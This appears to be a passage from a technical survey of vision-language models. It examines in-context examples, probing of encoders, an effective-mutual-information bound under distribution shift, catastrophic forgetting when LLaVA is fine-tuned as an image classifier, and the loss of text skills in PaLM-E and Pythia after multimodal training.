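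Zhang and colleagues also compared CLIP models of different sizes on five datasets. Larger models were not reliably better, and on TerraIncognita and SVIRO (images of car interiors), accuracy declined with size. This suggests a larger encoder alone would not solve the problem, though the comparison again measures CLIP's matching of images to text as well as its features.

### In-context examples as evidence of poor mapping

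Zhang and colleagues inferred mapping deficiency, rather than testing it directly, by rejecting the other two explanations and showing that labelled examples in the prompt helped. They tested the effect of examples on simplified tasks with equal numbers of images per class, so the scores without examples are often much higher than in the full tests. On iWildCam, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 63.4% with no examples to 78.0% with two and 100% with eight. On HAM10000, eight examples raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 53.9% to 74.2% and Gemini's from 54.0% to 72.2%. Neither model improved consistently on the molecules.

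Gains were again large in the conference version, but more examples did not always help. Gemini's accuracy on COVID X-rays rose from 74.2% with no examples to 87.0% with two, then fell to 79.8% with eight.

These gains fit the mapping explanation, but they also fit the others. A labelled picture can clarify what a class name means in a particular dataset, show the model what kind of answer to give, or lead it to use a feature it had not been using. Repeating the test with wrong labels would help distinguish between these explanations, because any remaining gain could not come from learning the correct mapping.

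The examples still helped when they came from a different domain than the test images, such as another camera location. The table compares gains in percentage points from the 2024 version.

| Model and dataset | Number of examples | From the test domain | From another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, iWildCam | 2 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4V, iWildCam | 8 | 36.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4V, HAM10000 | 8 | 20.3 | 13.9 |
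| Gemini, HAM10000 | 8 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Gemini, COVID CT scans | 4 | 29.2 | 27.5 |

This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found that one random example from another domain usually made Gemini perform worse. The number of examples may explain the difference. A single example shows only one class, and a model may repeat its label. Zhang and colleagues gave at least two examples, drawn evenly from the classes.

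The balance of classes among the examples affected Gemini's accuracy on COVID X-rays. Gemini scored 82.8% with eight examples split 4:4 between classes, but 69.9% with a 6:2 or 7:1 split, which is below its 74.0% with no examples. GPT-4V was less sensitive to the split on the same X-rays and gained 4.1 points with a 6:2 split.

Examples can also suggest a false rule. In another experiment, all examples of one class came from one domain and all examples of the other class from a second domain, while the test images reversed the pairing. Two such examples lowered GPT-4V's accuracy on a set of coloured digits from 89.6% to 49.0%. With eight, accuracy recovered to 80.3%, although the added examples followed the same false rule. On DomainNet, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 73.0% with two examples but reached 97.0% with eight, so the harm from misleading examples does not always persist as more are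 added.

### Where the information gets lost

CLIP's vectors pass through a projector and then a language model, so a probe on CLIP cannot show which of those two causes a wrong answer. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) trains separate probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, and repeats the training with shuffled labels. If a probe still scores well with shuffled labels, its score reflects the probe's own ability to fit labels more than the information in the model.

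*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to charts, using probes at every layer to recover the coordinates of data points. When the model answers wrongly, perception failed if the encoder's layers lack the coordinates, and the language model failed to extract the coordinates if those layers contain them. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) probes diagrams in a similar way and separates the language model's image positions from its text positions.

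Such tests show that the encoder is sometimes part of the problem. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) probes the encoders of six multimodal models instead of substituting CLIP. It selects 83 images on which Qwen3-VL's answers were especially insensitive to the visual evidence. The probes score between 0.86 and 0.91 on a comparison set, and lower on these images.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests 14 encoders and compares each probe with 1,000 versions trained on shuffled answers. The paper warns that a score near the shuffled level does not prove the information is missing. Its probes use the average of an image's patch vectors, which can lose an object's position even when the separate vectors record it.

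The language model also changes the visual information it receives. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) probes the image representations stored at each layer and finds that the best of them are more useful for separating objects from their background than the vectors that entered the language model. It also finds that some of the visual information in the language model worsens perception.

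In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how CLIP's image patches exchange information in three multimodal models and found that the language model could largely compensate. This makes it harder to identify the cause of poor accuracy by replacing or retraining one component and assuming the others work well. A weak encoder may reduce accuracy only slightly when paired with a strong language model, and retraining the language model may improve accuracy even if the encoder caused the original weakness.

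These tests all concern what a model perceives or how it connects features to answers, but tasks with several steps can fail in other ways. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trains models to plan a route to a treasure on maps from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 squares. Models that receive the map as an image do consistently worse than those that receive it as text, so part of the difficulty is reading the image. But when the treasure is further away than any training map allowed, most models fall close to 0% on the larger maps. The best text format, which lists coordinates, still averages 83%. Mapping features to labels cannot explain why models that received text fail, so the planning itself must also have failed to transfer.

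### Effective mutual information

Oh and colleagues measure how strongly a model's answers depend on its inputs, and how much of that dependence is lost when the data change. They do not try to locate a faulty component.

Their starting point is entropy, $H(P) = -\mathbb{E}[\log P]$, which measures uncertainty. It is zero when the answer is certain and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when two answers are equally likely. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer $Y$ that comes from knowing the query $X$, which consists of an image and a question:

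$$I(P_{XY}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}\right] = H(P_Y) - \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[H(P_{Y \mid X=x})\right].$$

Suppose half the images in a dataset show a spider, the other half show a beetle, and the correct answer names the animal. The mutual information between queries and correct answers is 0.69 nats. The mutual information between queries and a model's answers is zero if the model always answers "spider" or picks at random.

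Datasets differ in how much information their correct answers contain. To allow for this, Oh and colleagues subtract the value for the correct answers from the value for the model's answers, and call the result effective mutual information (EMI):

$$\mathrm{EMI}(P_{XY};\theta) = I(P_X \otimes P_\theta) - I(P_{XY}).$$

Here $P_X \otimes P_\theta$ is the distribution of queries paired with the model's answers. The loss under distribution shift is the EMI on the original data minus the EMI on the new data.

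EMI does not measure correctness. A model that called every spider a beetle and every beetle a spider would have an EMI of zero, the same as a perfect model, because its answers still depend completely on the images. Oh and colleagues prove that EMI is close to a score based on preferences between answers, but only if the model's answers follow nearly the same distribution as the correct ones. If the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most $\delta$, EMI and the preference score differ by at most $\delta + 4.4\,\delta^{1/8}$. Even for $\delta = 0.01$, this bound allows a difference of about 2.5, several times the total information in the spider example.

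### The bound and a worked example

The paper's general theorem states that the loss of EMI is at most

$$\begin{aligned}
&\hat{H}\left(D_{\mathrm{JS}}^{1/2}(P_{X_v}\|Q_{X_v}) + D_{\mathrm{JS}}^{1/2}(P_{X_t}\|Q_{X_t})\right)\\
&+ \hat{H}\left(\bar{D}_{\mathrm{JS}}^{1/2}(P_{X_t \mid X_v}\|Q_{X_t \mid X_v}) + \bar{D}_{\mathrm{JS}}^{1/2}(P_{X_v \mid X_t}\|Q_{X_v \mid X_t})\right)\\
&+ 4\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_X} D_{\mathrm{JS}}^{1/4}(P_{Y \mid X=x}\|Q_{Y \mid X=x}) + 8(\delta_P + \delta_Q)^{1/4}.
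\end{aligned}$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence that ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2$ for distributions with no overlap. The top line measures how much the images and the questions have each changed. The middle line measures changes in which questions accompany which images, and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the sum of the average divergence over the old data and the average over the new. The term with the factor 4 on the bottom line measures concept shift, where the correct answer to the same query changes. $\delta_P$ and $\delta_Q$ are upper bounds on how far the overall mix of the model's answers differs from the mix of correct answers, on the old and new data respectively. $\hat{H}$ is the largest combined uncertainty of the correct answer and the model's answer for any single query.

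Suppose the original data are photographs of spiders and beetles in equal numbers, and the new data are drawings of the same animals. The question is always "Which animal is this?" If a model correctly names the animal in every photograph but gives each answer a probability of one half for every drawing, its EMI falls from 0 to −0.69.

The photographs and drawings do not overlap, so the image term is $\sqrt{0.69} \approx 0.83$. The images that accompany the question have also changed completely, which adds $\sqrt{1.39} \approx 1.18$. The model's uncertainty about the drawings makes $\hat{H} = 0.69$, and the remaining terms are zero. The bound is therefore $0.69 \times (0.83 + 1.18) \approx 1.39$, twice the actual loss. The correct answers contain only 0.69, so the model could not have lost more than that, and the bound does not narrow the range of possible losses.

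Now suppose the model answers "spider" with complete certainty for every drawing. It is still right half the time, and its loss is still 0.69. Because it is always certain, $\hat{H}$ is zero and every term that measures a change in the images disappears. The model's mix of answers is now wrong, with $\delta_Q \approx 0.22$, and this alone gives a bound of about 5.5. The images and the loss are the same in both cases, but different terms in the formula account for the loss, so those terms do not identify its cause.

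The inequality can fail when there are many possible answers. If there are 10,000 equally common animals instead of two, and the model still calls every drawing a spider, it loses $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, but the right-hand side cannot exceed $8(\log 2)^{1/4} \approx 7.3$. The error comes from a lemma in the proof that limits the difference between two entropies without accounting for the number of possible answers. Free-text questions have far more than 10,000 possible answers, so the printed formula is not guaranteed to hold for the kind of task on which Oh and colleagues tested it.

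### How well the bound tracked measured quality

The experiments use a simplified version of the bound, which keeps only the top line and the term with $\delta_P$ and $\delta_Q$. This version assumes that each question still goes with the same images, and each image with the same questions. Under that assumption, the images cannot change if the questions stay the same. But many of the tests blur the images and leave the questions alone, so they test the formula outside its stated conditions.

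Oh and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and its successor LLaVA-NeXT, both in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, on 61 distribution shifts. They created 34 by combining blurred or frosted images with questions containing typing errors or replaced words, and 27 by combining less familiar images with translated questions. They used neural networks to estimate the mutual information from vectors representing the images, questions and answers.

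The win rate, used as the measure of quality, is the share of questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to its own. The rank correlation between EMI and win rate was 0.65–0.79 for the artificial shifts and 0.46–0.72 for the natural ones, depending on the model. Changing the estimator and the vectors gave correlations from 0.27 to 0.91 on the natural shifts. GPT-4 received text descriptions instead of the images, so it could miss visual errors that the descriptions did not cover.

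The estimated bound had a correlation of 0.75 with the loss of EMI on the artificial shifts and 0.57 on the natural ones, so a straight line through the points would account for about 56% and 32% of the variation. Many of the 61 shifts combine the same altered images with the same altered questions, so they provide weaker evidence than 61 separate shifts would.

The method could still help predict a loss in performance before anyone has written correct answers for the new data, because the bound correlated moderately with the loss even without the term that requires those answers. EMI itself needs reference answers, but once its estimator is trained, it is about 138 times faster to compute than GPT-4o's judgements.

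Oh and colleagues attribute poor image classification and hallucination to distribution shift. LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" on POPE could be an example, if it results from a lack of yes-or-no questions in the training data. However, almost any test differs from the training data in some respect, so finding a shift after a failure explains little. Measuring the distance between two datasets also cannot show whether the model failed to detect the object, misunderstood the question or gave its usual answer.

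## LLaVA fine-tuned as an image classifier

Unlike distribution shift, which changes a model's inputs, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Zhai and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects LLaVA by treating it as an image classifier. They describe their work as the first evaluation of catastrophic forgetting in multimodal models. They found that most multimodal models classify images worse than their own vision encoders do, and that fine-tuning LLaVA on one set of images usually lowers its scores on others. The losses after fine-tuning are better evidence of forgetting than the gap with the encoders, but their size depends heavily on how the answers are scored.

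### The EMT procedure

The procedure, EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality), uses four datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and miniImagenet contains photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection. For each photograph, the model receives the question "What is the object in the image?" and an instruction to answer with a single object from the dataset's list of classes. For MNIST, the question is about a number instead of an object.

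LLaVA answers in free text, so it may write "The object in the image is a deer" instead of "deer". GPT-3.5 receives this answer and the correct label, but not the image, and outputs yes or no to indicate whether the prediction is correct. This includes cases that Zhai and colleagues found hard, such as whether "dog" is a correct answer for an African hunting dog.

### Multimodal models and their own encoders

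The table gives percentage accuracy for three vision encoders, tested zero-shot, and for the multimodal models that use them.

| Model | Vision encoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | (itself) | 77.36 | 95.39 | 76.04 | 78.92 |
| LLaVA-7b | ViT-L-14 | 56.96 | 56.71 | 34.53 | 14.12 |
| LLaVA-13b | ViT-L-14 | 53.84 | 67.67 | 44.79 | 30.11 |
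| Otter | ViT-L-14 | 49.59 | 78.11 | 57.63 | 14.94 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | (itself) | 73.75 | 88.17 | 85.09 | 85.84 |
| LENS | ViT-H-14 | 22.84 | 12.97 | 0.03 | 7.08 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g-14 | (itself) | 63.67 | 89.72 | 78.86 | 83.84 |
| InstructBLIP-7b | ViT-g-14 | 45.12 | 94.95 | 17.00 | 12.76 |
| InstructBLIP-13b | ViT-g-14 | 37.49 | 88.72 | 17.70 | 14.82 |

The one exception to the pattern is InstructBLIP-7b, which beat its encoder on CIFAR-10 by about five points. On miniImagenet, it often wrote captions instead of class names. Given an image of an African hunting dog, it described a dog in front of a forest "with a sign that says walker hound". Walker hound is another class in miniImagenet, so the model probably copied the name from the list in the prompt into its caption.

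Zhai and colleagues call the performance gap between the models and their encoders catastrophic forgetting. But forgetting requires an earlier ability, and they have no earlier score for LLaVA as a classifier. LLaVA has to write the class name itself, whereas CLIP compares the image with every class name and always returns one of them.

Forgetting can't explain the whole gap, because LENS scored lowest of all without any multimodal training that could have caused forgetting. LENS feeds the output of separate vision modules to an unmodified language model. It answered "bird" for an orchid, a dolphin, a mushroom, a girl and a boy. Zhai and colleagues suspect that its language model, Flan-T5, was too weak.

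### Fine-tuning on one dataset

The fine-tuning experiments do compare the same model before and after training. Zhai and colleagues turned each dataset into questions with answers of the form "The object is a(n) airplane." They trained LLaVA on one dataset at a time for up to three epochs (passes through the data). In some runs they trained only the projector, and in others they also trained the language model with LoRA. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. The table gives EMT accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

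| Training data | Parts trained | Epochs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projector | 1 | 20.5 | 90.5 | 47.3 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projector | 3 | 17.1 | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Projector | 1 | 26.2 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Projector | 3 | 17.9 | 31.5 | 83.9 | 22.6 |
| MNIST | Projector | 1 | 97.2 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
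| MNIST | Projector | 3 | 98.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projector and LoRA | 1 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 0.4 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projector and LoRA | 3 | 2.8 | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Projector and LoRA | 1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 84.5 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Projector and LoRA | 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 92.2 | 14.1 |

Training the projector on CIFAR-10 for one epoch also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 and miniImagenet. Two more epochs removed most of the gain on CIFAR-100. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a little fine-tuning improves the alignment between image and text features, while too much makes the model overfit. They keep this explanation in the conference version, *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024).

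With LoRA, most of the forgetting happened in the first epoch. The model trained on CIFAR-10 improved slightly on the other datasets over the next two epochs, so longer training didn't always cause more forgetting.

The high scores on the fine-tuning dataset, such as 94.6% on CIFAR-10, may partly reflect memorised answers, because Zhai and colleagues tested on a random 20% of the training images. The drops in accuracy on other datasets are not affected, because the model had not been fine-tuned on those images.

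### "The airplane is 8"

Fine-tuning also changed what the models wrote. A LLaVA model trained on MNIST with LoRA answered "The airplane is 8" when asked to classify an airplane. Another, trained on miniImagenet with LoRA for one epoch, called a cat a black-footed ferret and a frog a rhinoceros beetle, though the prompt listed only the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When Zhai and colleagues trained only the projector on the same data for one epoch, the model correctly named an airplane, a cat, a deer and a frog, but called a truck an automobile.

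Zhai and colleagues describe such answers as hallucinations caused by fine-tuning, in which the model produces text from its new training data regardless of the question. Because that data used only one question-and-answer format, the models may have overfitted to the format as well as to the class names.

When LLaVA misnamed an image, the wrong name still depended on the image. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on CIFAR-10 with LoRA for three epochs and counted its answers for ten miniImagenet classes. The counts for four of those classes are below.

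| Correct label | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|
| French bulldog | dog 94.6%, cat 3.6%, deer 0.9% |
| Aircraft carrier | ship 75.2%, airplane 24.8% |
| African hunting dog | dog 62.1%, deer 24.2%, bird 6.1% |
| Arctic fox | dog 73.5%, cat 17.6%, deer 4.4% |

The model chose "ship" for most aircraft carriers and "dog" for nearly all French bulldogs, whereas a model that had stopped using the image would have given the same mix of answers for every class. Zhai and colleagues infer that the visual information survives fine-tuning. The table supports this only for broad categories, since eight of the ten classes shown are dogs, and the answer "dog" does not show whether the model still distinguishes a saluki from a Tibetan mastiff.

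"Dog" is also a true answer for a French bulldog. The model lost the use of names outside its new training data, at least in its answers. GPT-3.5 may have accepted some of these broad answers, which would explain why training on CIFAR-10 with LoRA cut the score on CIFAR-100 to nearly zero but slightly raised the one on miniImagenet.

### A different way of marking the answers

Zhai and colleagues also marked the answers using CLIP's text encoder instead of GPT-3.5. They encoded each answer and every class name, and counted the class name nearest to the answer as the prediction. This method counts "The airplane is 8" as "airplane", while GPT-3.5 marks it wrong. The table shows accuracy under each method, in per cent.

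| Model and training | CIFAR-10, GPT-3.5 | CIFAR-10, nearest name | CIFAR-100, GPT-3.5 | CIFAR-100, nearest name | miniImagenet, GPT-3.5 | miniImagenet, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 56.7 | 68.1 | 34.5 | 44.9 | 14.1 | 28.4 |
| 7B, CIFAR-10, projector, 1 epoch | 90.5 | 90.7 | 47.3 | 45.4 | 34.9 | 27.1 |
| 13B, original | 67.7 | 78.6 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 30.1 | 34.3 |
| 13B, MNIST, projector, 3 epochs | 22.6 | 78.9 | 20.8 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 50.8 |
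| 13B, MNIST, LoRA, 3 epochs | 38.1 | 77.3 | 30.1 | 58.4 | 15.6 | 43.2 |
| 13B, CIFAR-10, LoRA, 3 epochs | 95.5 | 95.5 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 19.7 | 8.6 |

With GPT-3.5 grading the answers, fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on digits with LoRA lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost 30 points. Matching each answer to the nearest class name instead showed a drop of about one point on CIFAR-10 and gains of 12 points on CIFAR-100 and nine on miniImagenet. In these runs, fine-tuning mostly damaged the form of the answer. An answer such as "The airplane is 8" is useless to anyone who asked for a class name, but a model that had forgotten what airplanes look like could not produce it reliably.

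The evidence that a little fine-tuning helps also depends on how answers are scored. With GPT-3.5 as judge, one epoch of projector training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by 12.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 20.8 on miniImagenet. When answers were matched to the nearest class name instead, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and fell by 1.3 on miniImagenet. The apparent improvement may come largely from answers in a form that GPT-3.5 was more likely to accept, rather than from better alignment of image and text.

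Zhai and colleagues conclude that both methods show similar forgetting. That is true of the 13-billion-parameter model trained on CIFAR-10 with LoRA, which dropped below 10% accuracy on CIFAR-100 either way, but not of the models trained on MNIST.

They also fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-10 without a language model attached. After 15 epochs, its accuracy had fallen from 76.1% to 11.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.5% to 5.7% on miniImagenet. Badly formed answers cannot explain these losses, because CLIP can only choose among the names it receives. Its ability to match images to names had deteriorated. LLaVA's frozen encoder protects it from losing visual features in this way.

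### The minority-collapse argument

Zhai and colleagues draw on a theory of ordinary classifiers to explain forgetting. The final layer of such a classifier has one vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. It multiplies each vector by the image's features $h$ to get a score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. When every class has the same number of training images, long training tends to produce neural collapse, in which features from the same class converge to a single point and the class vectors spread out at equal angles, about 96 degrees apart for ten classes.

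Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what happens when some classes have far more images than others. They simplified the network to its final layer and treated the features as free variables:

$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\mathcal{L}(W h_{k,i},\,y_k),$$

with upper limits on the average squared length of the class vectors and of the features. Here $n_k$ is the number of images in class $k$, $N$ is the total, $y_k$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose each majority class has $n_A$ images and each minority class has $n_B$. For any two minority classes $k$ and $k'$, the optimal vectors satisfy

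$$\lim_{n_A/n_B \to \infty} \left(w_k^\star - w_{k'}^\star\right) = 0.$$

The classifier can then no longer distinguish the minority classes, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. In their experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 with seven large classes and three small ones, the small classes' vectors became parallel at a finite ratio.

Zhai and colleagues apply the result to fine-tuning by treating every class missing from the new data as a minority class with zero images, which makes the ratio infinite. The theorem doesn't quite cover zero images, but its conclusion still holds in the simplified model. The vectors of the missing classes affect the loss only by competing with the correct class. Replacing them with their average therefore never raises the loss, and it makes them shorter overall, so they must be equal at the optimum.

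However, the theorem describes the optimum, not how close a network gets to it after a few epochs of fine-tuning. Accuracy on the old classes can also fall to zero without any collapse if the new classes always receive higher scores.

The argument extends from classifiers to LLaVA only by analogy. Zhai and colleagues treat the preceding text as the input and the next token as the class, and expect forgetting whenever fine-tuning omits tokens that the earlier data contained. But when they trained only the projector on CIFAR-100, the language model's output vectors stayed fixed and could not merge, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 64.5% to 31.5% between the first and third epochs. Minority collapse in the output layer cannot have caused that loss, but a shift in which tokens the model prefers could have.

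Language models should also collapse less fully than image classifiers, because the word "dog" can follow many different texts and the model needs to keep track of which one it is continuing. In 13 of 14 text-only models, Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that 79–91% of the variation in the internal vectors was among contexts with the same next token. Complete neural collapse would reduce this to zero. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reports that signs of neural collapse increase as language models grow and train for longer, so the theory may apply in part. Neither result concerns the fine-tuning of a multimodal model.

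### Missing training data as a rival explanation

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, investigated the same gap between multimodal models and their encoders. They argue that models such as LLaVA classify badly mainly because they were trained on too few examples linking images to class names. This is effectively a reply to Zhai and colleagues, though they do not cite them. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and its encoder on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

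| Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, free answer without a list of classes | 22.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, most probable class name | 35.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, most probable name, adjusted for its probability without the image | 47.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, linear probe on the last layer | 77.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, projector fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.7 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 74.8 |
| CLIP, trained linear classifier | 85.2 |

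Rewording the question changed LLaVA's accuracy by at most about three points. Restricting its answers to the class names helped much more, as did correcting for names that the language model is more likely to produce regardless of the picture. Part of the gap therefore came from how LLaVA selects an answer. Asking LLaVA to think step by step raised its accuracy on a flower dataset from 10.2% to 18.1%, but the same instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy on ImageNet by only 1.6 points.

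The probe on LLaVA's last layer came within about eight points of the classifier trained on CLIP's vectors, so most of the information needed for classification had passed through the projector and the language model. Training the projector alone was enough to match CLIP, which shows that generating text did not in itself prevent LLaVA from classifying images as well as CLIP.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name appears in LLaVA's training data. LLaVA's accuracy was 82.7% for classes whose names appeared more than 10,000 times and 3.0% for those whose names appeared fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between this frequency and accuracy was 0.76 for LLaVA and −0.13 for CLIP, so the rare classes were not simply harder to recognize.

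This correlation may partly reflect vocabulary. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the label, so a model that called a Tibetan mastiff a dog got no credit. Accepting synonyms raised LLaVA's accuracy by only 1.8 points, but this still gave no credit for broader terms such as "dog". LLaVA may have recognised objects it could not name, which fits the probe's high score.

Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA could also learn to classify images from captions containing the class name, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass". On a dataset of car models, fine-tuning on captions raised accuracy from zero to 85.4%, compared with 90.4% after fine-tuning on direct classification questions.

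### Mixing old and new data

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better classification helps with harder questions. They built ImageWikiQA, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions such as where the animal in a picture comes from. If the picture shows a guinea pig, the model has to recognise it and recall that guinea pigs come from South America. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia, and the researchers kept those that GPT-4 could answer only when told the object's name.

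| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | ImageWikiQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 38.0 |
| Original model, told the object's name | 55.9 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet only | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet and LLaVA's instruction data | 49.8 |

Random guessing would score 25%. The mixed training was a form of replay, combining 1.28 million ImageNet examples with all 665,000 of LLaVA's original instruction examples. This training closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original model's score and its score when told the object's name. Scores on three other benchmarks, including POPE, changed by at most 0.3 points. The researchers used all of the old data, so the experiment does not show how much of it was necessary.

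The drop to 30.6% after training on ImageNet alone supports Zhai and colleagues' finding that narrow fine-tuning does harm. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of reasoning and knowledge. But they probably trained only the projector, since their LoRA runs on ImageNet failed. If so, their explanation is doubtful, because the language model's knowledge, such as where guinea pigs come from, would be intact. More likely, the retrained projector made the model name the object regardless of the question. Asking the same questions with the object's name in place of the image would have distinguished between these explanations.

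### Newer models and better labels

Newer multimodal models have narrowed the gap with encoders, even though their designers did not target image classification. In *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), Qwen2-VL averaged 95.0% on four general datasets and 91.2% on six specialised ones. The best encoder, SigLIP, scored 95.1% and 93.0%, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 75.3% and 47.1%. Liu, Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to better language models and more varied training data, which broadly agrees with Zhang and colleagues. But each question offered just 26 options, with the wrong ones chosen at random, so a model seldom had to distinguish between similar classes.

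Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave the models all 1,000 ImageNet class names and relabelled the test images for 625 of the classes. Their results again depend on the scoring method. LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, scored 43.4% on the original labels when its answer had to match a listed name exactly. Replacing answers outside the list with the nearest class name raised this to 52.7%. The model reached 62.0% with the same replacement but no list in the prompt.

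Correcting the labels helped the multimodal models most. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%. Kisel and colleagues suggest that models trained on ImageNet had learned some of its labelling errors. With the original labels, a classifier that repeats these errors can therefore outscore a multimodal model that names the objects correctly.

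## What a language model loses when it is trained on images

Zhai and colleagues found that fine-tuning can damage LLaVA's answers about pictures. Training on pictures can also make a language model worse at text-only tasks. This loss can occur while developers are making the model multimodal, before anyone fine-tunes it for a narrower task.

The likely cause is again a shift in the data. The language model learned from long and varied text, such as web pages, books and code. LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning then updates its weights on about 665,000 examples. Srivastava and colleagues count only 40,688 of these (6%) without an image. Many of the others require only a single word or phrase as an answer. Because the model uses the same weights with and without images, updates that favour short visual answers can also change how it continues an ordinary paragraph.

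### PaLM-E's 87% loss

Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) reported an early and severe case of this loss in *PaLM-E*, named after a Google model that plans robot actions and answers questions about images. They built three sizes of the model by joining vision encoders to PaLM, a text-only model, and training the two together. Only 0.5% of the training mixture was plain text. They then compared each version with its original language model on 21 text-only tests, four of generation and 17 of understanding. The table gives the average scores.

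| Version | Generation, before | Generation, after | Relative change | Understanding, before | Understanding, after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-E-12B | 32.4 | 4.1 | −87.3% | 64.7 | 55.0 | −15.0% |
| PaLM-E-84B | 47.8 | 18.4 | −61.6% | 72.3 | 69.2 | −4.3% |
| PaLM-E-562B | 53.8 | 51.7 | −3.8% | 78.2 | 78.5 | +0.4% |

The 87% loss therefore applies to the smallest version on four tests, although Srivastava and colleagues at one point attribute it to all 21. Three of the four consist of factual questions, and the fourth, Lambada, requires the model to supply the last word of a passage.

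Most of the understanding tests are multiple choice, which hides part of the loss because a model can score points by guessing. On Winogrande, where the model picks which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, PaLM-E-12B fell from 68.3% to 55.3%. That is a relative loss of 19%, but guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about 71% of its margin over guessing.

On Lambada, the same model fell from 57.8% to 1.4%. Part of this drop could come from a change in how the model answers, since a model that writes something like a caption gets no credit even if it knows the missing word. The largest version improved slightly on Lambada. Most of its remaining loss came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where it fell from 81.4% to 74.6%.

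Freezing the language model prevented any loss on text, but made the model worse at answering questions about photographs. On VQAv2, which tests this, PaLM-E-12B scored 70.3% with a frozen language model and 76.2% with a trainable one. The frozen version was better at detecting whether a robot's action had failed, with an F1 of 0.91 against 0.77.

### Nine language models before and after LLaVA training

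Srivastava and colleagues applied the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to nine language models. Five are ordinary versions of Pythia, a family of research models of different sizes. They measured generation with Lambada and understanding with four other tests. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, while WSC and Winogrande test whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. The table shows the loss in percentage points, so a negative number is a gain.

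| Language model | Parameters | Loss in understanding | Loss in generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Pythia | 410 million | −1.2 | 8.6 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | −1.6 | 5.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.6 | 8.1 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Pythia, instruction-tuned | 1.4 billion | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Phi-2 | 3 billion | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 7 billion | −1.0 | 2.0 |
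| LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Relative to its original performance, every model did worse on generation than on understanding. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that larger models usually forget less. The two 7-billion-parameter models fit this pattern, but within the Pythia family the loss in generation grew again above 1 billion parameters.

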